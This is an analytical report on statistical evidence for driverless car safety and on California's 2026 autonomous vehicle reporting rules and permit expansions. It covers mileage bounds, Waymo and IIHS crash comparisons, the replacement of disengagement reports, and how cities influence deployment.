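Showing that a car is better takes much more driving, especially if it is only a little better. The 11 billion miles in the table would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles, a distance they call "almost ludicrous". Large differences take far fewer miles to detect, which is why later studies of driverless cars could reach firm results on injuries.

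### Giving credit for what engineers already know

A car with a failure rate above the 3/n bound would probably have had a failure by now. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe enough. The bound also ignores everything else engineers know about the car. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting from a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before road testing, and updating it with the results. But few people could justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When testing produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the choice of prior.

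Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to solve this with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a partial belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the least confidence in the car.

In the main example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate, but the claim to be proved is only that the car is no worse than a human driver. For a clean record, the least favorable prior gives a 90% chance that the car just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is barely worse than a human driver, because a barely worse car is the hardest kind of bad car to detect by driving it.

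The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favor and wants to reach 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The good car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without causing a death, and the bad one has a 47% chance. The first probability is about 2.1 times the second, so 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, and needs 476 million miles without a death.

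The method requires fewer miles only because of the initial belief, and 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a lot to assume. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Companies could present such evidence under California's new safety case requirement. But if a car has killed people, the method can require far more driving than RAND's. With 43 deaths on record, it takes 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with about 5 billion under RAND's approach.

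### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new places. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to both cases. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target above, and the company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

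The new version could need more miles than the old one did, even though it starts with the old one's good record, because the assessor has less direct evidence about it. The assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in the old version, perhaps from verifying its backup systems, but knows the new version only by its resemblance to the old one. A 20% doubt about that resemblance is hard to remove by driving. An assessor who verified the new version just as thoroughly could again require only 69 million miles.

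The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. California requires 25,000 miles of driving before a light vehicle's approved area can grow. Driving that far without a crash would rule out crash rates above one per 8,300 miles. The state sets no mileage for a new software version. That may be reasonable, since requiring tens of millions of miles after each update would stop companies from fixing known faults. The evidence for a new version therefore has to come mostly from simulation, engineering checks and the company's process for approving releases.

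### Why falling disengagements don't fill the gap

Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so some researchers use them instead to measure reliability. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* treats a lower disengagement rate as a sign of a more reliable system and models how the rate changes over time. Zhao and colleagues had already fitted models of this kind to 51 months of Waymo's filings. They think forecasts from these models are useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

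Safety drivers can miss danger as well as overreact to it. If neither the driver nor the car notices a dangerous situation and it passes without harm, the company has no disengagement to count. As the software improves, drivers may also watch the road less closely, so the disengagement rate can fall partly because supervision has worsened.

Their other reason is that a trend describes past versions of the software, while the public shares the road with the latest one. An update can make a car more dangerous even if most earlier updates made it safer, and a forecast based on the trend wouldn't reflect this until failures started to appear. To rely on the trend, a company would need a well-supported argument that every update reduces hazardous failures, which the authors call "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". The same objection applies equally to a falling crash rate.

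### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

The best evidence now comes from cars already in service. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

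| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human rate were known exactly, which makes the intervals a little too narrow.

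Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that companies must file under a federal rule, the Standing General Order (SGO). Its benchmark for human drivers uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, because busy city centers have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

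These adjustments are reasonable, but they matter a great deal. The best check on them is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. They found 22% at least possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

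IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two studies used very different benchmarks for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's adjustments for location and unreported crashes explain at least part of the gap, and IIHS used a wider urban area. IIHS also excluded minor incidents that Waymo includes in its own cars' crash count, so its rate for Waymo's cars is lower too. The similar reductions are reassuring because the studies used different methods, but comparing the crash rate from one with the benchmark from the other would give a meaningless result.

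Changing the human benchmark can reverse the result. Cruise claimed that over its first million driverless miles it had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover think the study behind that benchmark may have counted some human crashes twice. They also note that the study had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small area of the city but used a different, higher rate for San Francisco as a whole. When they used Uber's 2020 trip and crash records for San Francisco instead, driverless Cruise cars crashed more often per mile than Uber's drivers, and Waymo's crashed less often. They considered the samples too small to settle whether either system was safer than a human.

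### What critics say about Waymo's results

Some critics object to comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also points to a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in recent car models.

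Another objection is that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, fell by about as much as injuries. That seems a good answer, and the 68% reduction in the IIHS study doesn't depend on injuries either.

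Waymo's reply about software is weaker. The company combines results from every version it has used since driverless service began, because each version alone has too few miles. Recent versions account for most of the miles, so the average isn't badly out of date. But the average can't show that the newest release is as safe as the earlier ones, and Waymo says it relies on its internal approval process for that.

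The studies are also less independent than they look. IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and it couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. It found 41 possibly reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but had no comparable mileage to divide them by. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, a method that covers every company that files federal reports but can't show which of them crashes more often.

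### Which outcomes have enough miles behind them

Across all five areas, Waymo has driven enough miles to show large reductions in injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries. The evidence quickly becomes weaker when the data are divided up. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but at the human rate its cars would have had only about two there. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

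IIHS had the same difficulty with its smaller sample. In Austin it found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. In San Francisco the crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers, perhaps because people there report fewer minor crashes to the police. Human drivers in the area had the lowest rate of police-reported crashes of the four places studied, though their injury rate was close to Phoenix's.

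Safety is hardest to show for deaths. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it includes them in the serious injury category and publishes no separate rate. Whether 271 million miles would be enough depends on the benchmark and on a handful of crashes. Without a death, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that a car matches the 2013 national death rate. American roads have since become deadlier, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles.

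The IIHS data suggest a higher human benchmark for city streets, about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes. A fleet would need to have no more than one to be clearly better at the 95% confidence level. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulator predicts what the car and everyone else would have done.

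All of this evidence is limited to the places and conditions in the data. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on streets mapped in advance.

### What a stage gate can certify

Fifty thousand miles of required testing is enough to measure problems that happen often. If a car has a system failure every 1,000 miles, the company will see about 50 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. The testing can also reveal a car that crashes every few thousand miles. It cannot show that a car will injure fewer people than human drivers do, because that would take nearly 80 times as many miles, even if the car injured no one. It also provides almost no information about deaths.

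A company can realistically collect that evidence only once it has a large fleet on the road. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot programs, along with rules designed to be revised as results came in. The 3/n rule gives some idea of how quickly such a program could grow. After n miles without a crash, the plausible worst case is an average of three crashes in the next n miles, or 30 in the next 10n. A thousand robotaxis driving 100 miles a day would cover California's 100,000 qualifying miles for light vehicles in one day. Unless the DMV limits the size of the fleet, those miles are therefore a poor guide to the number of crashes in the fleet's first year.

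## Why did California abolish the disengagement report in 2026, and what replaced it?

As late as April 2025, the DMV planned to keep the disengagement report and expand it. The department had circulated draft rules on August 30, 2024, and held a workshop on them that October. On April 25, 2025, it formally proposed a revised text, which drew 80 written comments and 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, its explanation of the finished rules, the industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". Developers had been criticizing the reports for years, as FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) describes.

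Companies asked the California DMV to count system failures instead of disengagements, a measure the agency had already drafted for deployed cars. The DMV agreed in December 2025. Its revision added the definition of a system failure to the testing rules, according to the accompanying *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Companies also won several smaller changes.

| Subject | April 2025 proposal | Adopted rule |
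|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Keep the report and expand it | No report; system failures and immobilizations instead |
| Hard braking, in permit applications | Explain what caused each event and how the company fixed it | Give measurements and the type of object, without an explanation |
| Immobilizations of deployed cars | Report monthly | Report quarterly |
| DMV requests for information about deployed cars | Answer within 10 days by default | Answer within a reasonable time |
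| Important changes to the safety case | Report within 10 business days | Report when applying for a permit or when the DMV asks |

People who valued the old report had little time to defend it. In 2018, Consumer Watchdog said in Automotive Testing Technology International that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology". The group isn't on the DMV's list of commenters for spring 2025, when the report still seemed likely to be kept. After the DMV dropped it, the public had 15 days in December to object, and another 15 when the DMV revised the text again in January.

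The Teamsters and the transit workers' and machinists' unions also sent comments, as did San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments. The Teamsters have since vowed legal action over the finished rules, according to Inside Global Tech. Two of the new measures address problems San Francisco officials had raised earlier. In January 2023, the county transportation authority told the CPUC that AVs were blocking traffic for minutes to hours, and that reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total. Companies must now report stranded cars. Police can also write up an AV for a traffic violation, under a 2024 law that the California Assembly Transportation Committee traces to complaints from the city's public safety officials.

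The DMV refused to attach automatic consequences to any of the numbers. Two members of the public had suggested a strike system, in which a company with more than three accidents would face a public hearing and possible suspension. The DMV replied that a fixed count would be too rigid, and that it could already restrict or suspend any company whose cars posed an unreasonable risk.

### Did the old rule cover routine takeovers?

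The DMV says in its statement that it dropped disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Elsewhere in the statement it says, more mildly, that disengagements are no longer "the most meaningful metric". It also lists the removal among changes meant to reduce the burden on companies. The milder claim is easy to accept, given how freely companies chose what to count, but the stronger claim depends partly on a doubtful description of the old rule.

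The old rule in the California Code of Regulations required companies to report only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, which excluded routine takeovers. The California DMV describes the rule more broadly, saying it covered any switch out of autonomous mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions". That description is more defensible for precautionary takeovers, because a nervous driver could reasonably think one was needed for safety.

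The DMV's description fits some of the filings, such as Apple's early ones, better than it fits the rule. The underlying problem was the rule's vague wording. The DMV could have addressed this by defining a safety-related takeover more tightly, listing standard causes, and banning the use of simulation to leave events out. It did add standard causes and a simulation ban, but applied them to system failures. In the passages explaining the change, it cites the industry's comments but doesn't analyze the filings.

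### What companies report now

The replacement is a set of six measures, and which ones apply depends on the company's permit.

| Measure | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
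| Miles traveled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Companies have not filed under these rules long enough to show how they will respond, so the opportunities for gaming discussed here are inferred from the wording of the rules rather than from what companies have done.

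### System failures

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final legal text, defines a system failure as a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This includes performance that is "degraded or inhibited". During testing, a company must report the date, time and coordinates of each failure that led the safety driver to take over, and explain the cause using set categories such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users.

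This removes several of the old distortions. Companies must report every such failure whatever their simulations predict, so they can't use Waymo's method to leave one out. Researchers will no longer have to invent their own categories of causes. Safety drivers should also feel less pressure to avoid taking over, because a takeover made only out of nervousness doesn't count.

Under the new rule, it can be hard to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a test car misjudges a cyclist's path and starts to turn across it, and the safety driver grabs the wheel. Every sensor and computer is working as designed, but the software has made a bad decision. This was clearly a disengagement under the old rule, since safety required the driver to act, but a company could now argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV's safety case requirement also treats faults and design shortcomings separately.

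The definition can also support the opposite reading. A system that misjudges cyclists is arguably not driving reliably, and a category for the actions of other road users would make little sense if only broken parts counted. The choice of reading could affect a large share of events, since wrong predictions accounted for nearly a third of the disengagements that Ward analyzed.

In the earlier example, two companies with identical fleets each had 200 takeovers in 100,000 miles, but one reported 200 disengagements and the other 20. Under the new rule, neither has to report the 60 courtesy takeovers or the 120 in which the driver was worried but the car would have coped. Both must report the five in which the system failed and handed over control. Whether they report the other 15, in which the car would have done something unsafe, depends on what they count as a system failure. A company that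 includes bad decisions reports 20 events, or one every 5,000 miles, while one that counts only malfunctions in the narrow sense reports five, or one every 20,000.

The gap between the two companies shrinks from tenfold to fourfold, which is an improvement. But the old gap came from takeovers that hardly mattered, and both companies reported the 15 dangerous ones. A company might now leave those 15 out. The other measures might not record them either, because a takeover that prevents a crash produces no crash report, and braking by the driver doesn't count as a braking event by the automated system.

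The new rule's list of required details for a system failure also omits who started the disengagement. Companies used to state whether it was the car, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger, which is how researchers could tell that most disengagements came from the drivers. The DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data and video from any failure, so it could check how a company classifies events, but it would have to know which takeovers to ask about.

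### Immobilizations

An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane by a driverless car that can't continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. For each one, the company reports:

- the date, time, coordinates and vehicle identification number
- the speed limit, and how many minutes passed before a human drove the car
- what the company tried before that, and how the car finally left the lane
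- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks
- whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 meters of it

Before this rule, the DMV learned of these stops only through social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The public was unlikely to notice one on an empty street at night. The new count covers deployed cars, which do most of the driverless driving, and it depends on an observable event rather than on what a safety driver was thinking.

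A company's cars can still block traffic without adding to its count. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives off on advice from a remote assistant doesn't seem to meet the definition, since no human drove or retrieved it. The text is inconsistent, though, because the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car may have left the lane. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, but those that later drove on without a human driver may not have met the definition. The CPUC's stoppage reports would include them, because they cover any car stuck for over two minutes.

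A company that waits longer before sending someone could therefore report fewer immobilizations while blocking more traffic. The rule also gives companies a reason to program cars to pull out of the lane before stopping, which would be good. But companies could instead make cars keep driving in doubtful situations where they should stop.

Outsiders can raise the count too. In 2023, activists disabled AVs by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The required details don't include a cause, so a car disabled on purpose may look the same in the data as one whose software froze.

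### Hard braking

A company must report hard braking by a test car's automated system on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. Braking counts as hard if it slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared (about 11 mph every second) for at least half a second. The company also reports the object the system identified as its reason for braking, how far away that object was and how fast the car was closing on it.

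Cars that brake suddenly can get hit from behind. The committee cites research finding that 58% of the AV crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators also investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

This measure is the least open to interpretation of the new ones, because the car's instruments record the event and nobody has to decide whether safety required it. Events should also be common enough to reveal a change much sooner than crashes could. One of the object categories is "no recognized object", which may help identify cars that brake for no reason.

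But a company could adjust its software to stay just under the threshold. This might be an improvement in ordinary traffic, if the car slowed down earlier and more gently, but it would be dangerous in an emergency. A car traveling at 35 mph needs about 25 meters to stop at 5 meters per second squared, but only about 15 meters at 8. The more likely danger is that engineers rewarded for fewer events would make the car slower to brake hard when its software hasn't clearly identified an object, even though few companies would knowingly risk hitting a pedestrian to avoid a line in a monthly report.

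The DMV narrowed the measure after companies commented, saying it wanted to avoid counting "benign safety maneuvers" that could mislead the public. Unexpected braking is riskier on faster roads, as the DMV argues, but the speed limit condition excludes many of the streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians. When the DMV explained why it keeps heavy trucks off most roads posted at 25 mph or less, it cited residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores. A company that tests only on such streets would have no braking events to report, regardless of how its cars behaved.

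### Miles and crashes

Companies with testing permits must now report each car's autonomous miles every month, and those with deployment permits must report their total miles every quarter. This closes the gap in mileage data for deployed cars and could let researchers calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

The testing rules don't require companies to divide their miles by road type, speed limit or weather, so a company can still improve its rates by choosing easier roads. Hard-braking rates have a further problem, because events count only on roads posted at 35 mph or more, while the mileage covers all roads. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first drives 10,000 of them on roads where events count and has 10 events. The second drives all of them on such roads and has 50. The second company's rate over all miles is five times the first's, but its rate on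 the roads where events count is only half the first's.

The crash rule has changed less. The old rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, gave companies testing autonomous vehicles 10 days to report any collision involving property damage, injury or death. The new rule also covers deployed cars, and requires companies to send California the full report they already file under the federal Standing General Order, but only for crashes in the state. If the federal government cancels the order, companies must keep reporting to California under the June 2025 version.

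Using one format for both governments makes the data easier to combine and saves companies from writing two reports. It also leaves California without its own definition of a reportable crash, so the state's routine data will omit any kind of minor collision that the federal order excludes.

### Notices from the police

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an AV apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review because the car seemed dangerous.

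All the other measures rely on companies to record and classify their own events. A notice comes from someone outside the company, and it can cover behavior that causes neither a stop nor a crash, such as running a red light.

The notice carries no set penalty, though. The California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the process as letting police "cite AV companies for moving violations". A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their license. The committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice, but the rules let the DMV demand more information and restrict or suspend a permit if the law has been broken.

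Notices can also get lost. After a traffic stop, the officer may leave the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company then has to find it and send it to the DMV. The 72 hours begin when the company receives the notice, as the industry had asked. The DMV says a company that never receives a notice hasn't broken the rule, although it must keep its contact details up to date. The committee worried that police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The adopted text requires them to do so only when there was no traffic stop.

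The number of notices will also depend on how many officers are watching and how much they care about AVs. A company could look worse in a city where police write up every illegal turn than in one where police ignore them. Notices are therefore better evidence of particular faults than of how often a company's cars break the law.

### When the data begin

Most of the new testing reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was August 26, 2026, counting from their adoption on April 28. By early December, the monthly reports that had come due on system failures, immobilizations and miles traveled covered only two full months, September and October. Two months is too short to show a trend, especially for rare events.

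Companies don't have to include the software version when they report system failures, immobilizations and braking events, although the DMV can ask for it when it investigates an incident. If a company's failures fall by half over the winter, the monthly reports alone won't show whether a software update caused the drop.

It is also uncertain how much of this the public will see. The DMV used to publish the disengagement reports each year. The new testing rules require companies to send their data to the DMV, but the reporting sections don't require the DMV to publish it. Companies can mark parts of their submissions as confidential, and the DMV says only that a redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law.

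## How was permission extended area by area, and how was it cut back?

Officials at the DMV and the CPUC decide in which areas a company's cars may drive, one application at a time. None of the figures that companies report to California changes those areas automatically. Waymo has been through the process most often. Between 2023 and 2026, its area for paid driverless rides grew from San Francisco and part of a neighboring county to include San José, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego. Over the same years, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet and barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state.

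Area limits apply only when the car has no safety driver. A company with a drivered testing permit can test anywhere in California, according to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a ruling that a CPUC commissioner proposed in September 2026.

### Waymo's four approvals

For each new area, Waymo first needed the DMV to approve a wider operational design domain (ODD). It then sent the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) an "advice letter", a short application with its Passenger Safety Plan attached. The CPUC lists the dates in its August 2026 decision.

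| Area | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the filing | Dec. 12, 2022 | Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | Jan. 11, 2024 | Jan. 19, 2024 | Mar. 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | Mar. 17, 2025 | Mar. 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
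| More of Northern and Southern California | Nov. 21, 2025 | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 |

The commissioners themselves approved the first application 3–1, along with a similar one from Cruise, after nearly six hours of public testimony. KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations* reports that the vote let both companies run as many cars as they liked at all hours. The approval therefore limited where the cars could go but not their number, although a thousand robotaxis will cause a city more trouble than fifty.

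The later applications went to CPUC staff, who may approve a request when they need only check "as a technical matter" that it fits what the commission has already authorized. In 2024 the staff took six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion, which the company called a "vote of confidence" (Fortune, *Waymo hails 'vote of confidence' as California regulators authorize it to expand*, 2024). Several opponents asked the commissioners to review the decision, and the commissioners upheld it that June.

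The fourth step was the largest. Until November 2025, Waymo's driverless area covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San José and little beyond the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked for permission to carry passengers in the newly added areas and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Changing the area and the vehicle at once may make it hard to tell which caused any rise in crashes in San Diego.

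This time, on May 1, 2026, staff asked Waymo for more information about how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during service-wide disruptions. Waymo described its age checks, in-car detection, incident teams and messages to riders. Staff then gave the public ten days to protest, half the usual time, and nobody did. The August approval let Waymo offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego and enlarged its service areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

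CPUC staff had to decide whether the updated safety plan covered the required subjects, not whether Waymo had crashed less or blocked fewer streets in its existing areas. The DMV was responsible for that question, under its general standard of unreasonable risk. The DMV made all four of its decisions before the April 2026 rules introduced a minimum of 25,000 test miles for a new area, so we can't judge from these expansions how well that minimum works.

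### Why the protests failed

The CPUC accepts six grounds for protesting an advice letter. A protester can argue that the company failed to give proper notice, broke a law or commission order, or made a material error in its data. A protester can also argue that the question is already before the commission, that it needs a formal hearing, or that the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, unless this last argument would reopen something the commission has settled. Policy objections don't count if the company is following the commission's rules.

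Besides worrying about blocked trolley tracks, San Diego's transit system argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade, which the transit system regulates, and that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis come. A committee representing the taxi industry made similar arguments about jobs. Waymo replied that neither group had found anything missing from its safety plan. Staff agreed that the protests were out of scope and noted that the commission had rejected such policy objections when it approved Waymo and Cruise in 2023.

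This is somewhat reasonable, since a company that meets the commission's general conditions shouldn't have to argue the policy again in each new city. But the commission wrote those conditions in 2020, before any company charged for driverless rides in California. It couldn't have considered the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, which San Diego's transit system gave as its example.

Staff directed such concerns to a general rulemaking that the CPUC opened in August 2025. San Francisco's transport agency filed comments there in February, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The rulemaking was still open when Waymo received permission for San Diego. But the protest may have had some effect, since in February it cited the blackout and in May staff asked Waymo about disruptions.

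### Does a new area need a new trial period?

Before a company carries passengers in a CPUC pilot, it must attest that its cars have driven on California roads for at least 30 days since it got its DMV testing permit. One question in the rulemaking was whether the company should do this again whenever its ODD changes.

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said no. Waymo argued that the 30 days were meant to give a new fleet some road experience, which an operating company already has. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted a new attestation for some changes and gave freeways as an example. San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted one for any change that materially affected the passenger safety plan.

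Baker sided with Waymo, and the draft requires no new attestation "solely due to an ODD modification". It requires more companies to publish their approved areas, road types, hours, speeds and weather conditions, and to send in changes within one business day of the DMV's approval. Tesla had objected that an ODD can contain trade secrets. San Francisco's county transportation authority had asked for advance notice of changes, but the draft doesn't add that requirement.

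The commission seems to have adopted at least part of the proposal. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reported on December 8 that the CPUC had voted 5–0 to change its rules for airport rides, which the same draft also covered. The September draft had kept the commission's own approval step for these rides, but Hale writes that the commission dropped it, so the commissioners must have changed some of the text. The passage on attestations probably passed too, but this is unconfirmed.

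Los Angeles's example turned out to be well chosen, because two months after the draft came out, the DMV found driverless Waymos too dangerous for freeways. But a 30-day trial would probably not have revealed the problem. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, and the incidents that led to its construction-zone recall happened the following April and May. A small test fleet could easily have driven for a month without coming across a badly marked lane closure.

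### Places where the city decides

Boston let an AV company expand one neighborhood at a time, which let officials look at each small step before agreeing to the next. In the fall of 2016, the city and the state agreed on rules for testing with a safety driver, and in January 2017 the startup nuTonomy began driving in an industrial park on the waterfront. At first it could test only by day and in good weather. That spring, after nuTonomy reported on its early driving, the city let it into the surrounding Seaport district.

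New York City's transportation department gave Waymo its first testing permit in August 2025. It covered up to eight cars, each with a specialist at the wheel, in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, and required Waymo to meet regularly with the department and share data. The permit was due to expire in late September, but the city extended it. Because the permit was short, the city could end the tests by letting it expire if it had doubts, whereas a California deployment permit continues until the DMV intervenes.

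In its test zone in the southeastern suburbs, Beijing has extended permission in stages based partly on where the safety operator sits. In late 2021, companies could charge for rides with an operator at the wheel. The operator could then move to the front passenger seat, later to the back seat, and from March 2023 out of the car altogether. California's permits distinguish only between having a safety driver and not having one, so Beijing's system gives officials more points at which to stop the expansion.

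It's hard to say whether city permits make driving safer. Boston's and New York's programs were too small for a useful comparison of crash rates, since a city that allows eight cars will have few incidents no matter how well they drive.

Airports are the only local bodies to which California gives a veto. A robotaxi company needs an airport's written permission before it can pick up passengers there. San Francisco owns its airport, so the city can refuse Waymo pickups at the terminal but not on city streets. The airport's 2025 agreement with Waymo granted access in stages, first with specialists at the wheel, then with rides for employees, and finally with rides for the public.

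### For and against local control

KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that local officials and ride-hail drivers have asked the CPUC to put cities in charge. A city's best argument for this is that it deals with the consequences, since its firefighters have to get past stalled robotaxis and its buses have to wait behind them. The dangers also vary from place to place, and state officials may know little about local conditions. A stopped car is an annoyance on a wide suburban road, but on San Diego's trolley tracks it can shut down a line.

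The main argument against a city veto is that it would create a patchwork of local rules, which is why the CPUC refused to grant one in 2020. Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities, and a single ride can cross several of them. A city might also block robotaxis for reasons unrelated to safety. San Diego's transit system, which regulates taxis, argued that Waymo would take customers from them.

Local refusals also affect people who want the service. Waymo's January 2026 application drew 29 letters of support, from groups including the National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The letters show that the two protesters didn't speak for everyone, though they aren't a poll of residents, and many of them praised Waymo's work with community groups.

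Delay may also lead to more injuries. Waymo's cars have had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. If the benchmark is right and robotaxi trips replace human driving, a city that keeps out ten million miles of Waymo driving will have about 30 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because some rides replace bus trips or walking and robotaxis drive some miles empty. A city would need strong evidence of other harms to justify the delay.

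California has recently given local officials more power over individual incidents while keeping permits with the state. Under the 2026 rules, an emergency official can draw a zone on the map that a company's cars must leave and may not enter, and the company has two minutes to redirect its fleet, according to the Sierra Daily News. The company must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores a zone may have its permit restricted or suspended. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes another law, Senate Bill 1246, which allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

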